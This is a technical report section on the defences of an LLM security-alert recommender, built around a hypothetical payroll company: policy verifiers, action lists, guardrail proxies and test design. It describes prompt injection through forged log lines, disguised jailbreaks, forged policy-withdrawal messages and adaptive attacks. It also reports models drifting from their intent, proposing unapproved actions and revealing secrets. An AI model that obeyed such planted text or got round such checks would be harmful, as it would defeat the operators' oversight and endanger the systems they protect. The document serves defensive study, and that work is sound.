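A recommender with outdated instructions can depart from policy even if its answers stay the same. Suppose the payroll company decides in January that only the head of payroll may approve isolating the server on the night before payday. If nobody updates the prompt, the recommender will keep sending these requests to the shift lead. A test that compares its answers with last year's won't detect the error, because both sets of answers follow the old policy.

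Changes to systems are easier to overlook than changes to rules. If the company moves its salary payments to an outside service, isolating the old server no longer stops an intruder from changing those payments. The recommender's four actions would all still work as designed, but none would affect the outside service.

Updating the prompt may not be enough if the memory contains cases decided under the old policy. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memory biases agents, an outdated memory could still influence the answer even when the agent had recognised the newer one. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that used an old postal code from its memory although the current conversation contained the correction. So after the rule about the head of payroll takes effect, forty stored approvals by the shift lead could still bias the recommender towards the old procedure.

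### Remedies

Repeating the rules works well against summaries that drop them. Chen's software stored the rules in a protected place and restored them word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. In a separate test, three models still completed 99% of permitted actions. But a forged operator message withdrawing the policy led to violations in 17% of trials, or 10% when the software marked the rules as impossible to override. The payroll company should therefore accept rule changes only through its own settings, never through text in the session.

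There is less evidence that repetition helps when the rule is still in the recommender's context but the recommender follows it less reliably. Gamage recommends restating the rules every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, and claims that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it. *SEQUOR* offers indirect support, since models tended to recover their initial accuracy when new constraints replaced the old ones. Repeating the rules takes so little effort that a SOC might as well insert the relevant ones right before it asks the recommender for a proposal. But it shouldn't rely on repetition for a rule as important as the disk copy, which ordinary software can enforce.

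Shorter sessions reduce both fading and the need for summaries. The simplest arrangement is a new session for every alert. For longer incidents, the limit should probably be in tokens, because Gamage found that the amount of text, not the number of turns, predicted failures. Mistral's 10.6 turns correspond to about 15,000 tokens, which a few large log searches could use up. That figure comes from one model, one formatting rule and a tolerance of 50%, so the SOC can't simply adopt it. When an incident lasts all night, the next session should get its facts from the SOAR case and its rules from the playbook, because a handover written by the model is another summary. Starting a new session doesn't remove harmful precedents, because the software loads them into it.

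Fixing the model version prevents unexpected changes by the supplier, so the SOC can test a new version before deciding when to switch. Three of the 12 models in Gamage's study had no fixed version, so their providers could have replaced them during the two and a half weeks of testing. For a recommender, the SOC should fix the model that writes summaries and the list of tools as well as the main model. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a SOC that stays on one too long may miss improvements, such as the lower susceptibility of newer Claude models to their own notes.

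Exceptions need an expiry date that software enforces. A note marked "valid until Friday" relies on the model to apply the limit, and the results with narrow notes suggest that models don't do this reliably. The payroll company could store the Lisbon exception as a record with the account, the reason, the approving analyst and the end date, and have the software stop retrieving it after that date. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times an approval has been used. In studies they cite, labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions, and revoking contradicted entries kept answers accurate when facts changed. Liang and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, having the software ask the user before a remembered preference can justify an irreversible action.

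Deleting the original exception may leave copies behind. If the recommender wrote a note about the Lisbon case and later cited it when closing three more alerts, all four records need to be deleted. Restoring an earlier prompt doesn't remove them. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that change over time, restoring the prompt did not bring back the original behaviour while the memory persisted.

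Retesting after each change is the only one of these remedies that applies to all four processes, provided that the company also retests after changes that are easier to forget than a new model or tool, such as a new payday, a revised playbook or a large batch of newly stored cases. The tests have to include long sessions and a copy of the real memory, because a recommender that starts each test with a short prompt and an empty memory could pass even if it skips the disk copy every night. After a policy change, the company also has to correct the expected answers before running the tests. It will still miss some changes, such as an unannounced update by the supplier, so it needs scheduled tests as well.

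## Checking recommended actions against fixed rules

A policy verifier is software that compares proposed actions with written rules. It doesn't read the usernames that can mislead the model, and it doesn't lose the playbook as a session grows. If a rule requires copying a server's disk before restoring the server, the verifier blocks a restore without a copy, whatever led the model to propose it.

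Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that a model can't serve as a security boundary because it reads hostile text and nobody can verify its reasoning. An action is easier to inspect because it is a request in a defined format. It also has to pass through a tool before it changes anything, so the tool is a good place for a check, even if the company later replaces the model.

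The verifier still depends on the records it reads. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's statements. A SOC has to be stricter, because its tools return log lines that outsiders wrote. The payroll company's verifier should query the storage system to find out whether a disk copy exists, provided an intruder on the payroll server can't change the storage system's records.

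No fixed rule can determine whether the 02:40 login was an attack. For example, in the SOC at Elastic, a company that sells SIEM software, the first model to assess an alert must begin its answer with a line giving one of two verdicts, one of four assessments, and a confidence of high or low (Elastic Security Labs, 2026). Ordinary software reads that line and closes the alert if the verdict is "false positive" with high confidence. The format limits what the model can trigger. But if a cover story leads the model to produce that result, the line will still be correctly formatted, and the software will close the alert for a real intrusion.

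### The list of actions and their targets

The payroll company can build its verifier in six parts: a closed list of actions, argument validation, rules about order, approval gates, rate limits and undo. The list comes first because every later rule refers to those actions.

Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the SIEM's manager has prepared. The model picks an action and a target, and the manager builds the command from a template for the right operating system, so the model never writes commands. The prepared scripts need as much care as the list of actions, since one action on the list can run a script that does almost anything.

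*SOCpilot*'s software logs and discards any action a model proposes that isn't on the list, even if it is a synonym for a listed action. Guessing the nearest entry would require judgment, which the check is supposed to avoid. The list should also include an option to do nothing, because a model that has to choose between four interventions may well pick one when none is needed. *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for an automated SOC, includes "monitor only" among its actions.

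Argument validation checks the target of a recommended action. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, an address must exactly match the pattern of an internet address, and the finished command may start only programs on a short list. The software also refuses any argument containing characters that could begin a second command. These checks cover only the form, so they would accept the address of the company's own mail server as a target.

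The payroll company should therefore also check that the machine exists in the device register and appears in the trusted fields of this alert. A proposal to isolate the file server because of a login to the payroll server would fail the second check, and an analyst would have to confirm it. Sometimes the proposal will be right, because intruders do move from one machine to another.

### Order, approval, pace and undo

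To enforce the order of actions, the verifier needs a record of what has already happened. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. The software allows a new call only if adding it to the calls so far forms the beginning of a permitted sequence. A policy can also carry a value between steps, so the payroll company could require that the server it restores is the one whose disk it copied. *SOCpilot*'s plans list actions without targets, so its rules can't detect a plan that collects evidence from the file server but restores the payroll server.

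A plan can also list the steps in the right order and still go wrong, for example if the disk copy fails halfway. The SOAR should therefore check again for a finished copy just before the restore. If one model investigates and another proposes the response, the record has to cover both. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system whose rules can trace an action back through several agents.

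An approval gate needs a record in the SOAR that names the approver, the machine and the case, so a claim in the model's summary that the shift lead has agreed is not enough.

Koutidis and colleagues use two rate limits, a ceiling on the number of actions per cycle and a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. The waiting period is meant for repetition like that in their live test, where 26 alerts about password guessing led to 36 proposals to block the attacker's address. Of the two limits, only the ceiling would help if a faulty rule isolated 300 different laptops.

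Each action also needs an undo step, or a note that there isn't one. *AgentSOC* starts every response in a dry run, which logs what the software would do without doing it, and prepares a way to reverse the response. A block on an address could expire after four hours unless an analyst renews it, so that a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it. The recommender shouldn't be able to lift a block by itself, because an intruder would try to trigger that. Restoring a server has no undo step, so recovering from a mistaken restore depends on the rule about copying the disk first.

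### Running "restore host" through the rules

*SOCpilot* has four rules. A plan must isolate the host if the logs show a reverse shell, it must collect evidence before restoring a host, and both restoring and isolating need approval. Suppose a model's whole plan is "restore host", the logs contain no reverse shell, and nobody has approved anything. The verifier goes through the plan three times:

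| Pass | Rule | What the verifier finds | Plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate the host after a reverse shell | No reverse shell in the logs | Restore host |
| 2 | Collect evidence before restoring | No evidence collection in the plan | Collect evidence, restore host |
| 3 | Restore or isolate only with approval | No approval on record | Collect evidence |

The verifier records both changes and the rule that required each one. Checking the new plan against the rules again changes nothing, because it breaks none of them.

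In an alternative mode, the verifier keeps the restoration and marks it as waiting for approval, so the analyst sees both steps in the right order. This mode seems better for the payroll company because somebody will eventually have to restore the server, and an analyst may not notice a step that software has deleted.

Because the passes run in a fixed order, a later one can undo an earlier one. If the logs did show a reverse shell, the first pass would add isolation to the plan, and the third would remove it because nobody had approved it. The company should decide in advance which rule takes priority. At night, the SOAR could keep the isolation in the plan and call the person who can approve it.

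### What *SOCpilot* measured

The study, from May 2026, used 200 closed incidents from the SOC of a financial institution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the policy rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. The violation rate is the share of recommended plans that break at least one policy rule:

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Violation rate | Unapproved restorations | Unapproved isolations |
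|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The verifier removed all 466 of these actions and changed 56% of the plans. Three repetitions of the experiment gave almost the same share.

Adding the rules made Claude's plans much worse by this measure, almost entirely because they contained more restorations. The study did not test why. The model may have taken a rule about how to restore a host as a hint that restoring was expected. GPT-5.2 improved by only seven percentage points, which the researchers call borderline. These results cover two models and one wording of the rules, which is too little to show what usually happens when a SOC puts its policy in the prompt.

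Only the approval rules changed any plans. No incident contained a matching reverse shell, and the rule about evidence never fired, apparently because the models had already put evidence collection before every restoration. The "restore host" plan above is therefore an illustration, not one of the 800. The researchers ran a separate check with 14 actions and 18 rules, of which 17 fired. This shows that the software can insert and reorder steps, but not how often the models' plans need such changes.

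The 87% violation rate is also less alarming than it sounds, because it measures how often plans included an action that required approval when none was on record, not how often the models would have bypassed a manager. The models were asked to propose actions for an analyst to review, and a restoration that needs approval can be a good proposal. But the required answer was a list of actions, with no way to mark one as waiting for approval, so a model that thought a host needed restoring could comply only by leaving the restoration out.

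For comparison, the researchers reconstructed what human analysts had done in the same 200 incidents and found no violations. This result depends on an assumption, because the public data contain no approval logs and the researchers inferred approvals from how they matched the analysts' recorded tasks to actions. The analysts had isolated a host in 191 incidents, and all of these isolations counted as approved. They hadn't isolated a host in the other nine, and the models proposed nine unapproved isolations in three of the conditions and eight in the fourth. An isolation therefore seems to have counted as unapproved whenever the analysts hadn't isolated a host themselves. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so no model could propose an approved one.

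The same assumption weakens the claim that the verifier did no harm. Recall in this study is the share of the analysts' actions that also appear in the model's plan, and the verifier didn't lower it in any plan. But none of the 466 actions it removed were in the analysts' records, so removing them couldn't lower recall and had to raise precision, the share of the model's actions that the analysts also took. For Claude with the rules, precision rose from 67% to 93%. Neither measure can show whether any of the removed actions would have been useful.

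The steps missing from the plans may matter more to a SOC. The analysts had reset administrator credentials in 191 incidents, so the four sets of plans should have included this step 764 times. They omitted it 515 times, or about two thirds of the time. The verifier did not reduce these omissions because it had no rule about credentials. At the payroll company, a plan could pass every check and isolate the server but leave the intruder with a working password. A rule requiring a reset after a suspicious login to an administrator's account would fix this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

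### When the rule itself is wrong

Fixed rules can also block the right action. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four such rules in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using a simulated airline service desk where a language model changes and cancels bookings. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the written policy forbade it. In 78% of the model's failures, the booking data ended up wrong without any error message. The rules checked each change against the booking data before it took effect. If a rule blocked a change, the model received the reason and could try something else.

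GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of tasks correctly with the rules and 29.6% without them. Repeating the test with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

Nearly all of the gain came from one rule about which bookings customers may cancel. It fired 161 times and was right every time, but another rule was right only 5% of the times it fired. A SOC might take months to notice a rule as inaccurate as the second, because a blocked action leaves no damage to investigate. Reddy and colleagues conclude that every rule needs its own audit. The rules also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden changes. If the payroll company's SOAR already blocks restores without a disk copy, a second check for the copy will rarely matter.

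*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the same family of simulated service tasks, but its checks had no significant effect. The benefit of such checks probably depends on whether the rules cover the mistakes a given model makes.

Automatic translation of a written policy can introduce mistakes. *NOMOS* gives the example of a rule that customers must confirm certain actions, which was attached to eight tools that only read data, so the system would have asked for approval to look up a flight. In a SOC, the same mistake would mean an approval request for every log search. Other checkers leave some judgment to a language model. *Sapien* allows conditions in plain language, such as whether a message is appropriate, and a small classifier based on a language model decides whether they hold. These conditions are flexible, but planted text can influence the classifier.

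A precise rule can work as written and still be unsafe. Elastic's software runs up to 16 queries for certain alerts before any model processes them. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same internet address in the past 24 hours, and the software closes the alert if it finds one. Most such alerts are probably harmless. But an intruder who works through an employee's infected laptop has the same address as the employee, so the employee's earlier login could lead the software to close an alert about the intruder.

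The payroll company also has to decide what happens when the verifier crashes. In the airline test, the software let the action through and logged the error. Errico's specification forbids this, and for a SOC that seems right, because an attacker who found a username long enough to crash the check could otherwise bypass it. An urgent isolation shouldn't be dropped either, so the SOAR should pass it to a person.

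### A closed list and a filter in one system

Koutidis and colleagues combined their closed action list with a second defence, a proxy that screens all of the model's inputs and outputs. They built it with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for this purpose, and kept most of its default settings. The proxy uses a language model rather than fixed rules to check each log line for attacks. After the recommender answers, another model call checks the answer for personal data and network details.

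Koutidis and colleagues compared the same model with and without the proxy. The model alone recognised 50 of 200 attack texts (25%), and with the proxy it recognised 189 (94.5%). False alarms rose from none to one in 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median time per line rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, mainly because a line that passes now takes three calls to a model. The 0.31 seconds covered only a short classification, so some of the added time comes from the analysis itself rather than the defence. A 14-second delay is acceptable in a SOC that waits for an analyst's approval anyway, but Koutidis and colleagues consider the proxy too slow for decisions such as whether to let somebody log in.

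The 94.5% applies to a narrow kind of attack. Of the 200 texts, 150 came from three public collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce harmful content, and the researchers wrapped them in log lines. The other 50 were versions of the same prompts with additions or disguises, such as encoded text or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The test measured whether the proxy detects a harmful request inside a log. A username announcing a security test contains no such request, and the proxy might well let it through. The proxy also examines each request separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several lines.

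A filter in ordinary code that reverses four ways of disguising text caught all 50 of the altered texts, with no false alarms and no calls to a model. But the researchers wrote it for those four alterations, and it can't detect a jailbreak in plain text. It takes almost no compute to run, and adding it to the proxy raised detection to 95.0%. Letting a small model decide which lines to send to the proxy cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but detection dropped to 58%.

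In the live test of the action list, the 54 alerts produced 41 proposals, each between 19 and 58 seconds after the alert. Koutidis and colleagues say the system contained both of the model's failures, the process with the wrong target and the four address blocks. But every action needed approval and nobody approved any, so the software would have sent no commands even without a validator. The list would not have stopped the address blocks, because each was a permitted action with a valid address.

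The missing proposals are a bigger gap. The model made only five proposals for the 28 alerts about reverse shells and account abuse, so at least 23 alerts received none. A closed list and a validator check only what the model proposes, so they could not catch these omissions. A rule like *SOCpilot*'s, which requires isolation after a reverse shell, could have added that step when the model left it out.

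### AARM and intent drift

Errico's specification, AARM, adds a record of the whole session to these checks. Vanta, which sells compliance software, donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, as Errico announced in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026). The alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is now developing it further. Errico lists requirements and possible designs but reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well such a system works.

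Software that follows AARM intercepts every action before it runs. It compares the action with the written policy and with what the agent has read and done so far. It can then allow the action, refuse it, change its details, ask a person, or defer it until more information arrives. It signs a record of each decision so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

The session record is useful when two permitted actions are harmful together. In one of Errico's examples, an agent may read customer data and may email business partners, but it shouldn't email them right after reading the data. The labels used in information-flow control can also prevent this kind of leak.

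A deferred action waits, along with any later action that depends on it. If nobody resolves it in time, the software refuses it by default. That works for a restore, which loses little by waiting, but it's wrong for isolating a server that is sending out salary data, because refusing lets the theft continue. The SOAR should call somebody before the time runs out.

AARM also covers intent drift, which Errico defines as an agent's own reasoning gradually leading its actions away from the user's original request, without an attacker. In his example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, reads related emails, notices a competitor's prices, and ends up reading confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason. Constraint drift is measured against rules rather than a request, so a recommender can stick to its task and still skip the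 disk copy, or follow every rule while investigating something nobody asked about. Koutidis and colleagues also use "intent drift", but for a single wrong choice, the address blocks in their live test.

Errico suggests measuring intent drift with the same technique that retrieval uses. Software turns the original request and the proposed action into lists of numbers and calculates

distance = 1 − cosine(request, action)

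The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common, so a larger distance suggests that the agent has strayed further. In Errico's example, an agent asked to summarise sales figures for its company's managers tries to email customer data to an outside partner, and the distance is 0.72. He doesn't propose a general limit, so each organisation would have to set its own by testing harmless and harmful sequences. The measurement is optional in AARM.

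This measure seems poorly suited to a SOC. "Restore the payroll server" is close in meaning to "investigate the login on the payroll server", so the most destructive action could get a low score. A careful investigation might lead from the login to a printer that the intruder used to reach the server, and checking that printer could get a high score. The measure also depends on the original request, but a recommender usually starts from an alert, which may contain an attacker's text. If the payroll company tries the measure at all, it should compare actions with the task in the playbook and use a high score only as a reason to look more closely.

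### A permitted block that does harm

Suppose the payroll company adds address blocking to its list of actions and lets the system block addresses without approval, since an analyst can lift a block within a minute. The intruder has administrator rights on the payroll server and forges log lines that show the server sending data to an outside address, which belongs to the bank that receives the salary payments.

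The recommender proposes blocking the address. The action is on the list, the address is well formed, and it appears in the alert, in a field that the company treats as trusted. No rule about the order of actions applies, and a single block doesn't reach the rate limit. The verifier therefore allows the block, which prevents the company from paying its staff. An error by the model could have the same result without an attack.

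*SOCpilot*'s verifier would have allowed it too. The models proposed 90 blocks of outgoing addresses that the analysts hadn't made, and none broke a rule, because there was no rule about blocking. The study didn't examine whether these blocks would have been sensible precautions or would have cut off services the institution needed.

The company could keep a list of addresses that nobody may block without approval, such as those of its bank, its tax authority and its email provider. The list needs owners in both the finance department and the SOC, because the night analyst may not recognise the bank's address. It goes out of date whenever a supplier changes address.

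*AgentSOC* sends an analyst plans with a high expected impact on the business. The payroll company could estimate the impact of a block by counting how many of its machines have contacted the address in the past 30 days. This would protect the email provider, which every laptop contacts all day, but it would miss the bank, which one server contacts once a month. The four-hour expiry would restore the connection, but by then the bank may have stopped accepting payments for the day.

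## Testing before release and during use

None of the payroll company's rules would have stopped the block on the bank's address, and the company might not have discovered the gap until salaries failed to arrive. A test could have revealed it sooner, but only if somebody had decided what to count. The threat register is a good starting point for that decision because each row already describes a failure the company wants to avoid.

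### What to count

| Threat in the register | Measure | Number of | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, false wiki entry | Hidden attacks | Attack cases that the recommender labels benign or leaves out of its summary | All attack cases |
| Planted instructions, permitted but insufficient action | Unsafe inaction | Attack cases in which it advises doing nothing or not escalating, or gives no advice | All attack cases |
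| Restore before evidence | Violation rate | Plans that break at least one policy rule | All plans |
| Isolation on payday, forged log events | Wrong actions that pass review | Wrong proposals that analysts approve | All wrong proposals that analysts review |
| Safeguards that fade | Compliance by session length | Sessions of a given length in which the recommender still follows a rule | All sessions of that length in which it followed the rule at first |
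| Cost of the defences | False blocks | Harmless log lines that a filter blocks | All harmless log lines |
| Cost of the defences | Delay | Urgent alerts that get a response later than the playbook allows | All urgent alerts |
| Cost of the defences | Lost useful advice | Cases in which the recommender gives correct advice only when the defences are off | All cases in which it gives correct advice with the defences off |

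The company should also measure the share of correct proposals that the verifier blocks. It should report compliance for each session length rather than as a single figure such as Safe Turn Depth.

The same recommender can look safe or dangerous depending on the denominator used to calculate its error rate. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and the best dismissed 91 of the attack alerts, or 40%. But about 92% of all the alerts it dismissed were harmless, because most alerts are harmless. A system that dismissed every alert would have scored 82% on that measure, even though it dismissed all 225 attack alerts.

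Combining the measures into one score can also mislead. Barnes gave models points for identifying the attack and containing it, and deducted points for wrong containment. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score, although it took at least one wrong action in 65% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score and the fewest incidents with a wrong action. Barnes capped the deductions and took no points away for failing to contain an attack. He says the score is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model. The payroll company should therefore set a separate limit for each measure.

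### Paired runs

To find out what planted text does, the company runs each case twice and changes only that text. In one version of the payroll case, the 02:30 username mentions a security test. In the other, it is an ordinary mistyped name. If the recommender flags the 02:40 login in the ordinary version but closes it in the planted version, the planted text caused the failure. If it closes the login in both, it still misses the attack, but a better defence against planted text won't help.

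Canale's models closed alerts about some attacks without any manipulation, and Shah found that Llama ran dangerous commands even after reading harmless logs. Without a second run that leaves out the planted text, a team would blame the attacker for both kinds of error. Pandey and Bhujang added planted text to every malicious entry, so they had no such comparison. Their results are still usable because the disguised instructions failed in every condition, which suggests that the model rarely overlooked an attack by itself.

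Harmless alerts need pairs too, since an attacker may want the SOC to isolate a healthy machine. The same method can compare two versions of a recommender, or one recommender with and without the policy in its prompt, as in *SOCpilot*.

In one test, Tsegai and colleagues had the model review its own decisions. The review changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the decisions that changed. If the review were neither helpful nor harmful, about half of the changes should have gone each way, so a split of 79 to 16 is very unlikely to be chance. A company that added self-review as a precaution would probably not expect it to do more harm than good.

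### Real logs and staged attacks

Pandey and Bhujang generated their log entries from templates. They point out that production logs have cut-off fields, parsing errors and vendor-specific formats, which could make planted text more or less effective. While developing his test, Barnes noticed that models contained threats less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source, so a recommender that seems cautious in a crude simulation may be less cautious in a SOC.

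The payroll company's own logs are the best source of harmless cases because they include its backups, its contractors and its unusual old printer. But they contain too few attacks, and some of the recorded verdicts are wrong. If an analyst dismissed a real intrusion as harmless last year, the replay would count the recommender's correct warning as a false alarm. A second analyst should therefore recheck cases where the recommender and the record disagree. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) takes its correct answers from the analysis done after an incident, when investigators know more than the analysts did at the time.

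For the attack cases, the company can stage attacks on a copy of its systems. *SIR-Bench* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 794 test cases based on 129 anonymised incident patterns that its developers re-enacted in controlled cloud environments. It is designed to catch "alert parroting", in which a model restates the alert without finding new evidence. A recommender can get many verdicts right this way because the alert's title often reveals the answer.

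Some test cases should have missing logs. In one approach tested by Tsegai and colleagues, the model chose each search after seeing the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search found a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing or that a log source had failed. *APTInvestBench* (2026) presents the same incidents under seven conditions that differ in the available telemetry. The payroll company could remove the network logs from a copy of each case and check whether the recommender reports that they are missing or closes the alert.

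### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of planted texts is useful for checking whether a change has broken anything, but the company also needs to test with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as programs.

Test results depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all of its secrets, but took longer, so a test that stopped after ten rounds would have made it look much safer than it was. Every reported success rate should therefore come with the number of attempts and a description of what the attacker could see.

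Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison, with 80 tasks and a defended Gemini model. An existing attack program succeeded in two tasks and their own adaptive attacker in six, using at most 25 attempts per task. This difference could be chance, though the larger studies found a difference in the same direction. The adaptive attacker did better when it updated its notes on successful strategies during the test. The payroll company's testers should likewise use what they learn from one case in the next, as an intruder would.

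*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy. The attacker rewrites the text to get past the checks, tries to make data appear to come from a trusted source, probes the fixed rules for gaps and persuades the person who gives approval. Persuasion deserves particular attention in a SOC, because planted text can reach the analyst through the recommender's summary.

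### Tests that include the analyst

A whole-system test starts at the login form and ends with an analyst's decision. If testers paste the test input straight into the prompt, they won't learn whether the portal would have truncated it or whether the verifier would have blocked the resulting action. Analysts should receive correct and incorrect proposals mixed together at their usual pace. They should know that tests take place but not which proposals are tests, and the SOAR platform must not carry out test actions that they approve.

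In Bono's experiment, analysts who saw the AI's false verdicts caught only about half of them. Another SOC may do better or worse, so it has to measure its own rate. Tests of the recommender alone can't measure this. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, record each investigation in detail for the analyst, but leave how analysts would use that record to future research.

A model can also produce different outputs for the same prompt, so each test case needs several runs. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is, but they don't replace testing a wider range of cases.

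### What agent-security benchmarks leave out

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 496 tasks with working tools, such as email, files and a simulated bank. A container isolates each run, and software records what the agent actually changed. The tasks cover five sources of risk: malicious users, planted text, contaminated memory, poisoned add-ons (called skills) and mistakes that occur without an attacker. Separate scores measure whether the agent prevented harm, recognised the attack and completed the legitimate task.

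These separate scores are useful for a SOC. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read planted text, it caused harm in less than 5% of tasks, but it clearly recognised the attack in only 3% to 11%. Ignoring the text may be enough for an ordinary assistant, but a SOC also wants to know when somebody has tried to manipulate its recommender.

Averaged over twelve models, the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome was 9% for planted text, 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for poisoned skills whose harmful code was hidden in scripts. The 9% may understate the risk from planted text, because those attacks used fixed templates. Li and colleagues let an attacker rewrite its text after each attempt only when it was talking to the agent directly. Attacks spread over several sessions produced unsafe outcomes in 51% of tasks. Even without an attacker, the share of tasks with unsafe outcomes ranged from 20% for Claude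 Opus 4.6 to 62% for GLM-4.7-Flash on tasks designed to be ambiguous.

The software around a model also changed the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 overall in one agent framework and 43.8 in another, so a supplier's score for the bare model may not apply to the finished recommender. An add-on defence called Shield reduced GLM-5's unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0% on one set of planted texts, but it also reduced task completion from 96.1% to 85.1%.

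Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the runs, including its own, and came first by a wide margin. Li and colleagues chose it as the grader because its judgments were the most stable and the closest to people's in a small pilot. It could still have favored its own way of working, so a SOC should have people check a sample of any automatic grades.

None of the 496 tasks involves triaging a security alert. The benchmark mainly counts harmful actions, such as deleting files or leaking data, but the worst failure in a SOC may be marking a real attack as benign without anyone noticing. It also doesn't test playbook rules or an analyst's review. The SOC benchmarks fill some of these gaps. Tsegai and colleagues test triage in a working SIEM, but without planted text. Barnes tests containment with planted text, but doesn't penalize a system for doing nothing. To cover all of this, a company would have to combine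 the benchmarks and add its own policy and analysts.

Public scores can also depend heavily on the kind of attack. Of the 225 attack alerts used by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning and only two from an intruder gaining higher privileges. Their system, in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common approaches. However, they designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. On a second simulated attack, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. This is encouraging, but with so few alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

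### How many trials are enough

If a recommender passes 120 attack trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. The confidence interval in many textbooks would run from 0% to 0% here, which wrongly implies certainty. For this reason, both *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) discuss an interval that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. With no failures in n trials, its upper limit simplifies to

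upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. After 120 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.84 / 123.84, or 3.1%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the company needs about 380 trials without a failure, since 3.84 / 383.84 is about 1%. If one trial fails, it needs about 560 in total. The company should fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad system.

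The trials also have to be different enough from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. But those trials used only 32 texts, with five runs each. If the model always reacts to a given text in the same way, there were effectively 32 trials, and the limit is 10.7%. For the payroll company, 380 usernames that all announce a security test would be much weaker evidence than 380 varied attacks.

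A low success rate per attempt may not help much if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 3.1% | 27% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |

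The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. GPT-4o followed one of Shah's planted commands in all five trials and ignored another in all five. Suppose 20% of texts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same text ten times has a 20% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who sends ten texts chosen at random has an 89% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better still. Measuring success within ten or a hundred attempts directly is therefore safer than calculating it from single attempts.

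Large volumes also turn a low false-alarm rate into many false alarms. The proxy built by Koutidis and colleagues raised one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. At a million lines a day, a filter with that rate would wrongly block 1,000 lines a day. This estimate rests on a single false alarm, so its 95% interval runs from about 180 to 5,600. If outsiders plant text in five lines a day and the filter catches all of them, analysts would have to find those five among about 1,005 blocked lines, which would take nearly 17 hours at one minute per line. If the company filtered only the lines that enter a prompt, and there were 20,000 of those a day, it could expect about 20 false blocks a day.

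### Four stages of release

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes that each increase in authority should bring its own requirements for evidence, checks, limits, recovery and audit. It finds fairly strong evidence for systems that only read and diagnose, and much less for systems that change things. The payroll company could release its recommender in four stages. The limits below are judgments that a SOC would adapt to its own risks:

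| Stage | What the recommender may do | Advance if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of closed cases | Analyse copies of old cases and staged attacks, with no access to live systems | It hides no more attacks than analysts do on the same cases, planted text changes no verdict in 380 varied pairs, and no forbidden step gets past the verifier | It exceeds a limit. The team then changes the design and repeats the test with new cases |
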